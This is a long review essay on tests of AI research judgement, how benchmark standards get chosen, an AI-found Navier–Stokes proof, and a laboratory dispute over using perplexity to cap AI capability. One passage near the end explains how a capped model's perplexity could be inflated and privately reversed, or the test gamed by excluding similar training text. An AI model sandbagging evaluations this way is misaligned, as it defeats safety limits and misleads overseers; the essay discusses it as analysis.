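Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published up to the end of 2024. The two papers in a pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. The researchers showed language models the titles, abstracts and dates, asked which paper had more citations, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

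They then tested the models on 1,000 other pairs. Each model saw every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and had to pick the more cited paper both times to be marked correct, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best model, a version of the open model Qwen3, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before the training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

The trained judge also did well on questions unlike those in its training. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, and a version trained only on computer science papers improved at physics and mathematics too. When both papers in a pair involved the same academic, training still raised its score by at least 8 points, so the judge wasn't simply learning which research groups attract citations. It also picked the ICLR submission with the higher review scores 88.5% of the time. This is surprising because Cortes and Lawrence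 found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among papers that NeurIPS had accepted. One difference is that Tong and colleagues used submissions in general, not just accepted ones, and it is easier to tell a weak paper from a strong one than to rank two strong ones.

The main limitation is that the judge reads a finished abstract, which usually reports that the idea worked. A researcher choosing a project has to decide before there are any results.

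Citations are also a debatable measure of quality. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's view that good judges, taken together, can set a standard for matters of taste. But citation counts include everyone who publishes, not only good judges, and people sometimes cite a paper because it is convenient or wrong. *TastyBench*, an early attempt from December 2025, measured quality by how quickly papers gather citations. It found that models near the frontier predicted this badly, and raised the suspicion that citations were a flawed proxy. Predictions have improved since then, but that doesn't remove the suspicion, because a model can predict a poor proxy well.

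Tong and colleagues also used one of their judges to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. However, three other language models made the comparisons, and nobody carried out the ideas. The main results compare models only with one another, so they don't show how well researchers would do at either task.

### Experts' preferences

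*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced people would prefer. The value of an AI safety project can depend on how future systems will behave, so it may be impossible to check a choice against results.

The study began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer them. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the new proposals from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

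Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. From recordings of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work, 21% to different views of how much importance, novelty and tractability matter, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal.

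Baig and colleagues therefore used a judgement only if the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. The scores of researchers who had taken part in a different discussion agreed with 77% of these judgements. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would produce a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so only Fable 5 did detectably better than guessing, and the margin was narrow. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests.

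Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its total of 60% implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is well below chance. Models and researchers alike had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations show that they often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The question gave the models a ready-made standard, and one would expect systems trained to satisfy requests to apply it, even when instructed to judge something else.

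Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic judgement, whether a proposal's methods are sound, on 1,099 proposals labelled from reviewers' comments. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), the models in that test were strongly biased towards approval. An adviser who approves nearly everything is little help to someone who has to choose a single project.

### What researchers did next

Another way to score a choice is to compare it with what researchers chose in the same position. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) took 19 recent machine learning papers, summarised each project's goal and results so far, and asked models to choose between two possible next steps. The project's own researchers had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. One project had trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. The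 choice was between giving the agents tools such as citation tracking, which the project's researchers had recommended, and letting human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

The test had 80 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders. The eight models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining pairs, their answer changed with the order.

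Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction in 61.1% of their 95 answers. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so Trehan and Chopra don't compare these results directly with the models'. The models' scores can be roughly converted, because a model whose answer depends on the order would agree with the authors half the time if it saw one order at random. On that basis, the lowest-scoring model would agree with the authors in 54% to 59% of cases, and the highest-scoring in about 75%. The models therefore seem to match the authors about as often as people do, although the people answered far fewer pairs.

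This may not mean much, because always picking the direction whose text is more similar to the project description would do even better. It would match the authors' direction in 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. Trehan and Chopra also don't call agreement with the authors "accuracy", since the other direction might be better.

In one of Trehan and Chopra's examples, a group had built a team of AI agents to assist scientists, and the system passed tasks to the right agent 90% of the time. The group wanted to improve the software that coordinated the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to work on keeping the agents on track during long tasks, reasonably arguing that a 90% success rate at each step leaves only a 35% chance of getting through ten steps. But when Trehan and Chopra asked it to predict what the group would choose, it answered correctly.

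In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for whole research communities. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers people published between January and August 2026. One language model divided each idea into parts, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan. Another checked whether any closely related document shared each part, and rarer matches counted for more.

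People don't match one another closely by this measure. In code generation, for example, the 2026 papers scored only 11% when Zhong and colleagues compared them with each other. The AI proposals did much worse, averaging 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the choice of earlier papers to cite. Part of this gap could arise because the sets of AI proposals were smaller and so had fewer chances of a match. But when the researchers had two of the models write up to 17 times as many proposals, the score levelled off well below the human one. The human authors also had an advantage because, unlike the agents, they could read each other's new work during 2026.

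It is doubtful that matching human ideas measures taste. Eleven reviewers rated 96 of the AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas of the six models, but its proposals received the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched very few, but its proposals averaged 46.9, the highest of the six models and close to the papers' 49.5. These averages are rough because reviewers rated only about 16 proposals per model, but they are evidence against treating a match with human ideas as a sign of quality.

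Zhong and colleagues put more weight on the averages. Reviewers gave the AI proposals 38.5 overall and rated their chances of success at 50, compared with 71 for the papers. They gave the lowest chances, 47, to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. However, the papers reported completed research, and ideas that fail early rarely become papers. The reviewers also suspected that AI had written 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers, so the blinding only partly worked.

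The models' proposals shared a problem with a human paper far more often than they shared an approach. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models know what to work on but struggle to turn it into a concrete approach. But human papers also share problems more often than approaches, because approaches are more specific. Relative to human papers, only one of the two models the researchers analysed in this detail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, falls further behind on research plans than on problems. The other, Llama 4 Scout, stays at roughly a third of the human level on both.

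### Ideas that researchers carried out

All of these tests mark a choice by what other people thought or did. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, found out what happened when people tried the ideas. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. For the new one, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, rated the results out of 10:

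| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it doesn't establish that they were worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

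Si and colleagues found that reviewers' ratings of an untried idea were mostly only weakly correlated with ratings of the finished project. For AI-generated ideas, the more exciting the proposal had seemed, the less exciting the result tended to be. The answers in Baig and colleagues' test are also experts' judgements of untried proposals. Discussion may have made those judgements more reliable, but a model that matched all of them could still pick projects that turn out badly.

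### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Jaffe and Sherburn give every task a numerical score, so they don't need reviewers. They keep the real tasks secret but describe one they didn't use. The problem is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a large pool of web pages in nine languages. A small language model is then trained on that text, and the score is how well it predicts good-quality writing in those languages.

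The system taking the test describes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the system then decides what to try next. The system can use one powerful chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models on eight tasks, usually six times each, and recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits without AI advice. They used the best expert attempt at each task as the human baseline.

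The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. When a model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, if the expert passed that score after 4 hours and the model took all 40, the multiplier is 0.1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, at 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously from task to task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, and one by an expert about $9,123.

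The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, a rate that would make it grow 16-fold in a year. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of the final solutions on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert's gets 1. Solution quality has doubled only every 14.6 months, or grown about 1.8-fold a year, with no sign of speeding up.

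Both findings can be true because progress on a task usually slows down, so a small lead in score can mean a large lead in time. If an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, a model that is always about 5% ahead reaches 1.00 in half the time. Its multiplier is therefore 2, although it may finish at only 1.05. The final score is a better guide than the multiplier to whether AI finds solutions that people wouldn't, though the multiplier better reflects how much computing AI could save.

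Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem and the score in every task, so the test measures how well a system chooses means to a given end. It also doesn't require much originality. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and neither these nor the experts' submissions had a major component that was new to the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one.

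The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

One variation comes closer to testing whether models can choose a standard. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. The models had to devise their own tests of whether they were improving, which amounts to choosing a proxy. Opus 5.0 seems to have chosen better proxies than the older Opus 4.5. It often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score badly. Opus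 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both falls could be chance, and no experts tried this version, so it's unclear how much people would have slowed down.

### What this would do to AI forecasts

Choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect on Jaffe and Sherburn's measure as doubling chip speed, so the multiplier matters to people who forecast AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tried the multiplier in the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development. Under the settings that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used in August 2026, research taste doubles about every 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, compared with every 4.6 points in Jaffe and Sherburn's results.

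Substituting this figure raises the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone keeps AI progress accelerating, from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that it arrives before 2030 rises from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the parts of research taste they didn't measure, including deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. If those parts improve more slowly, the acceleration will be weaker. The tasks also use one chip and a quick, reliable score, whereas leading laboratories run huge experiments in parallel and often have no such score. The estimates could also be too cautious, for example because developers may not yet have trained models specifically to choose experiments.

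They also tried an economic model of self-improving AI. If AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself under most of the economists' estimates. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of the estimates, and only if experiments took up no more than about 30% of spending.

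### Choosing the question

Kanke let the models decide what to investigate. Six models received seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, with the code, and had to use them as inspiration for new research. Each model proposed five small experiments for every paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. It set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Separate AI agents then attempted all of them, so there were results to compare even for the experiments ranked last.

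AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) as sound, valuable and new. "New" mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet, which is easy to achieve when the original paper is a few weeks old. The judges thought that 73 of the 194 also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would have suggested. Among the experiments that the agents completed, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only about 5% opened a new direction. The models also tended to have the same ideas. Given one paper, the four larger models, alone and in teams, all began with the same check of an argument in its appendix.

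OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol together proposed 84 of the 126 experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 10 and Claude Fable 5.1 proposed 7. But the judges recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the two Claude models' experiments, so it isn't clear whose choices were better overall.

The models were less impressive at choosing among their own proposals. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke could not show that this was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. The difference was 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), so a useful advantage is possible. The models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them in much the same order. Their first choices also passed their thresholds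 more often than their last choices (47% against 29%), so a laboratory that followed these rankings would run a lot of experiments that came out as expected.

Designing an experiment didn't noticeably help a model predict its outcome either. A fresh copy of the model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions predicted it about as accurately.

AI models gave all the ratings, and two of the three that judged value were also among the six being tested. Every experiment ran regardless of its rank, so the models had little reason to rank carefully. The 5% figure is especially hard to interpret because no researchers did the task for comparison. Kanke asked for cheap experiments inspired by a particular paper, so most researchers would probably have built on the paper too.

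### Comparing the tests

| Study | Right answer | AI result | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | More citations | 82.7% (best model) | No comparison |
| Baig and colleagues | Experts' preference | 60% (best model) | 77% |
| Trehan and Chopra | Authors' next step | 67.5% in both orders (best model) | 61.1% in one order |
| Zhong and colleagues | Ideas in later papers | 18% of human level (average) | 100% by definition |
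| Si and colleagues | Ratings of finished projects | 3.41 out of 10 | 3.97 out of 10 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Score on a fixed problem | 2.3 (best model) | 1 by definition |
| Kanke | AI judges' ratings | 47% sound, valuable and new | No comparison |

These numbers are on different scales, so comparing the same model across tests is more informative. Opus 5 chose experiments about as well as the best experts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, but was near chance at predicting which safety proposals experts would prefer. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, yet it proposed few of the less obvious experiments in Kanke's study. Skill at choosing how to pursue a research direction doesn't seem to guarantee skill at judging or finding one, although differences in subject and marking could explain part of the contrast.

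Models also seem better at producing worthwhile options than at choosing between them. In Kanke's study, about three in five of the experiments that the larger models proposed were sound, valuable and new, but Kanke could detect little benefit from those models' rankings. The models Baig and colleagues tested were mostly no better than chance at choosing between proposals. The high scores for predicting citations look like an exception. Special training can't fully explain them, since GPT-5.4 did nearly as well without it. Finished abstracts and large differences in citations probably make the task easier.

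In some tests, models with better general scores made better choices, as people who trust benchmarks would expect. Jaffe and Sherburn found strong evidence of this, since the multiplier rose closely with Epoch's index, and Kanke's larger models clearly outdid the smaller ones. The pattern did not hold in Zhong and colleagues' study, where models had to anticipate other researchers' choices. Two older models matched more human ideas than four newer ones, even though the newer models' training data might have included some of the 2026 papers.

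The comparisons with humans vary widely in quality. Jaffe and Sherburn's is the most demanding, because experts did the same tasks as the models under the same limits and only the best attempt counted. The 77% in Baig and colleagues' test applies only to pairs on which a researcher had a strong and confident preference. Trehan and Chopra's figure comes from a small pilot. Only Si and colleagues compared people's own ideas with an AI system's after somebody had carried out both, and their AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Kanke proposes giving models and researchers the same budget to divide among their own experiments, and letting them revise their plans after the first results.

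## How stories of benchmark progress leave out who set the standard

News about AI rarely covers tests of judgement like these. More often it reports that a system has passed some mark, such as human performance. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* includes among AI's milestones a vision model that beat estimated human performance at classifying objects in 2015. The test was ImageNet, a yearly contest to name what a photograph shows. Short accounts of the milestone leave out the choices the contest's organisers had to make before any program could pass or fail.

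### The choices behind a score

The organisers chose to test naming objects rather than counting them or judging how far away they are. They picked 1,000 categories, about 120 of which were breeds of dog. They also gave each program five guesses per photograph and counted it right if any guess matched the label. This was reasonable, since a photograph often shows several things but has only one label, but it greatly lowered error rates. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the 2012 winner was wrong about 15% of the time with five guesses and about 37% with one.

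Somebody also had to decide what counted as human performance. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report results for two people. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. Researchers generally used the first figure, which programs beat in 2015. If they had used the second, programs would have beaten it by 2014, when the winning program's error rate was under 7%.

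The progress was still real. Under the same five-guess rule, the best error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. Raji and colleagues object to the conclusion that scores on ImageNet, or on a set of language tasks called GLUE, measure vision or language understanding in general. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through rooms of oddly specific objects until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

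Choosing which ability to test involves a judgment about what is valuable. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects proposed tests for human-level AI. In one, a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee, and in another it must turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. A system could easily pass one and fail the other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the word "intelligence", like "health", both describes something and expresses approval of it, so nobody can define it without deciding what is desirable. This doesn't make measurement hopeless, since doctors who disagree about what health is still agree that pneumonia reduces it.

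Researchers often pick benchmark tasks because current systems fail at them. Programs beat the human baseline on GLUE about a year after its release in 2018, so Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues built a harder replacement, which they describe in *SuperGLUE* (2019). They asked other researchers for suggestions, received about 30, and dropped tasks that were too easy for an existing program or too hard for people without long training. The remaining tasks were ones that people could do and the programs of 2019 mostly couldn't.

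If researchers introduce a test when scores are low and drop it when they are high, a chart of many tests will show one steep climb after another. Systems do have to improve for scores to climb, but the chart leaves out abilities nobody has thought to test. It also tends to lose abilities on which scores stay flat until people stop reporting them.

Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks and found that only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. They also warn against reusing questions written for another purpose. An exam that forbids calculators, for example, will contain numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it may be a poor measure of how well the model handles harder numbers.

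Finally, someone decides which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely available weights received about 30% between them. The site's organisers disputed parts of the analysis.

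Private testing matters because chance can inflate the highest rating. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves a version's measured rating by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the 27 ratings will be roughly 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct the error if the company releases the version it tested.

A report that someone passed a driving test doesn't need to mention who designed the test, and neither do reports of many AI scores. The omission matters when people draw a broader conclusion from the score, such as that a system is close to general intelligence or could take over work in which choosing the standard is most of the job.

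People may not have chosen the standard very carefully either. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt goals without good scientific or social reasons. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because this brings money and reputation, even when the scores poorly predict how well a model will work in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of Chollet's ARC puzzles. They acknowledge that the puzzles are meant to encourage a wider range of approaches, but think the puzzles have become another leaderboard to climb. If they are right, a machine could choose standards as well as the field has without choosing them wisely.

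### When the training works too well

Some AI developers also think that the choice of standard now deserves more attention than it gets. In the essay *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argues that AI has reached half-time, and that in the first half researchers won recognition by inventing training methods and testing them on existing benchmarks. Yao points out that even ImageNet has been cited less than a third as often as the program that won its 2012 contest.

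Yao thinks the field has now found a general recipe, which is to train a model on vast amounts of text and then use rewards to train it to reason. A researcher might spend months on a method that raises the score on one benchmark by 5%, only for the next general model to raise it by 30% without targeting that benchmark. Yao therefore thinks deciding what to test matters more than training, because models will soon do well on almost any clearly stated test.

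Yao argues that the field has been choosing standards badly because AI beat champions at games and most people at exams without changing the economy very much. Yao blames this partly on tests that differ from real work. Most benchmarks give a system a task and leave it alone until it finishes, whereas someone in customer service has to keep talking to the customer. Benchmarks also treat tasks as independent, so they don't measure the kind of improvement a programmer makes by working on a company's code for a year.

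The economic evidence has weakened since April 2025, as AI has taken on more paid work. A slow effect on the economy could also have had other causes, such as the time firms need to reorganise. But Yao's main argument doesn't depend on this evidence. If optimising for a given standard becomes easy, the choice of standard will account for more of the difference between good and bad results. Yao expects researchers to make that choice, and suggests they think more like product managers, but doesn't show that AI systems couldn't learn to make it too.

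### A famous problem as a benchmark

Mathematics provides the clearest recent case, because the machine's success is impressive and the standard obviously came from people. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the question to roughly 90 years ago. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute included it among seven problems, each with a $1 million prize.

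According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at OpenAI directed about 10,000 AI agents, which proved that the flow can break down. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for stating and verifying mathematics. Quanta Magazine calls it by a significant margin the most important proof an AI model has found.

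People posed the problem, singled it out, attached a prize to it and decided to set the agents to work on it. They also chose its exact wording. Under the institute's official statement, a breakdown counts even if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof used such a force. Mathematicians still wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can. Who chose the method of the first proof is less clear. Live Science reported that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

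*25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) describes AI companies as racing to solve the best-known open problems to show what their models can do. Famous problems suit this purpose because the public can appreciate the achievement without understanding the mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and that using problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

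Their argument depends on how solving problems used to lead mathematicians to understanding. Anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. A solution was therefore a reliable sign of understanding, but only because people had no other way to solve the problem.

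*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a group in Cambridge that tried to automate proof by working out how people find proofs. Language models now seem to offer another way, since they prove interesting theorems without the group's insights. A theorem can therefore be proved without anyone learning much, though this doesn't show that the models understand nothing. As with other proxies that become targets, the measure could keep rising without any rise in what it stood for.

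### Do mathematicians agree on the goal?

Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but did not sign it, because mathematicians have different aims. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, want to understand in order to solve problems. Gowers made this point in an essay a quarter of a century ago, and doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. For them, a proof is much closer to the real goal than the word "proxy" suggests.

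Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, also finds no consensus about goals, but thinks that proving theorems cannot be the goal by itself. A computer could apply the rules of deduction to the axioms forever, and every line it printed would be a theorem. It could also produce open problems by conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order. Almost all of this would be worthless. The Navier–Stokes problem is different because people had reasons to care about the answer, and a list of theorems doesn't contain those reasons.

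Several mathematicians blame their own profession for forgetting this. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan points out that universities count papers and citations, and finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) thinks the field mistook theorems for its real product long before anyone trained a model.

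Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives a personal example of how a standard that rewarded being first prevented people from understanding a result that one of them had already found. After leaving academia to found a company, Bessis gave one last invited conference talk and announced a new theorem on the final slide, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof and build a theory around it. But Bessis had already claimed the credit, so nobody had much reason to do the work.

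Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes changing the standard by giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations". This would reward more of what the medallists value, but such explanations might not remain a reliable sign of human understanding, because developers could also train models to write good ones. Litt imagines a machine that writes beautifully about its results and asks fundamental questions of its own. He still sees work for mathematicians in that case, since people would have to learn what the machine had found.

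Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding matters even to people who only want answers, because without it they cannot work out what they need to know. A hospital manager who doesn't understand why patients are waiting may ask a mathematician for the best nursing rota, when the useful question is how many beds to keep free upstairs. If Cohn is right, understanding is partly an ability to choose problems, and people who stop acquiring it will choose worse ones. The medallists similarly say that years of training also teach people to formulate new questions.

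### Why the proof still counts

Proving someone else's conjecture can take great ability and more than mechanical skill. Fermat's Last Theorem was over 350 years old when Andrew Wiles proved it, and nobody thinks he is less intelligent because he didn't pose it. If such a proof is evidence of great ability in a person, it should be in a machine too, unless there is reason to think the machine used a method that works for nothing else. The range of problems that AI systems have solved makes this unlikely.

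The other author in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, goes further and predicts that the medallists' objections will seem less convincing with time. Nguyen agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics, but argues that ideas of what understanding involves have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and on proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Determining longitude was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. Nguyen thinks that if machines make some celebrated problems easy, people should look for new ones.

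The longitude example is a good reply to nostalgia, but it is less helpful on the choice of problems. Sailors wanted a position and didn't care whether a person or a satellite worked it out. Many mathematicians want to know why a result is true, and a machine's proof may not give them that. Even if mathematicians follow Nguyen's advice to look for new problems, someone still has to decide which ones are worth looking at.

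In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics could be "solved", as many people say chess has been. They quote Buckmaster's description of the Navier–Stokes result as "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits the shock of losing to a machine, but chess has fixed rules and every game ends, while mathematicians who answer one question still have to decide what to ask next.

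Kempes and Krakauer take a different lesson from chess in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026). More people play chess now than ever, even though engines have long beaten every human. Runners still enter marathons, although cars are faster. This is encouraging for people who do mathematics because they love it, but it doesn't bear on whether machines can choose good problems, since those people would have the same reason to do mathematics either way.

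OpenAI's proof is strong evidence that AI can meet an extremely demanding standard, but weak evidence about whether it can choose one, because people had already made the important choices. The agents must have used judgement to choose intermediate results to aim for, but they could tell whether a result was useful by whether it helped to prove the theorem. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, worries that company publicity, which the mass media repeat uncritically, gives a distorted picture of what mathematics is for. An accurate headline would have credited AI with the proof and people with the question.

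### Arguing over a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to disagree in public about how to measure their models. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

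Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. For a passage of *n* words:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. If these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for a three-word passage, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

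Scoring a model on how well it predicts text has advantages over an exam. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, and a model can keep improving long after it would have got full marks on most tests. But someone still has to choose the text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI used its own code, and a model that predicts OpenAI's code well may be worse at predicting legal judgments or poems.

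Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The first and third objections are connected, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would not restrict those gains, so companies would have a reason to use reinforcement learning more.

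Gaming is an unusual worry here because a company under a limit wants its model to look worse. Suppose it shifts half of each correct word's probability to other words. The probabilities in the example become 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the perplexity doubles to 8. The company could reverse the change privately and lose nothing. Inspectors with full access to the model could catch this trick, but subtler ones, such as leaving out training text that resembles the test, would be harder to detect.

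Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since a measure that suits one laboratory's methods could disadvantage another's. That is no reason to dismiss either argument. But the dispute shows how much can depend on the choice of measure, which ordinary reports of progress leave out. The evaluation group METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the underlying measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. By that measure, progress suddenly accelerated, but Jaffe and Sherburn found steady growth when they scored the quality of models' solutions to research problems.

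### Who sets the agenda inside the laboratories

AI companies may know better than anyone whether their systems can choose good research problems. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside four leading laboratories. According to Kanke, its report found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, even though companies say agents write much of their code.

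One explanation is that the agents weren't good enough. They had taken over work whose results a laboratory can check quickly, whereas it may take a year to find out whether a research agenda is any good. In tests of research judgement, models were often poor at choosing among proposals, which fits this explanation.

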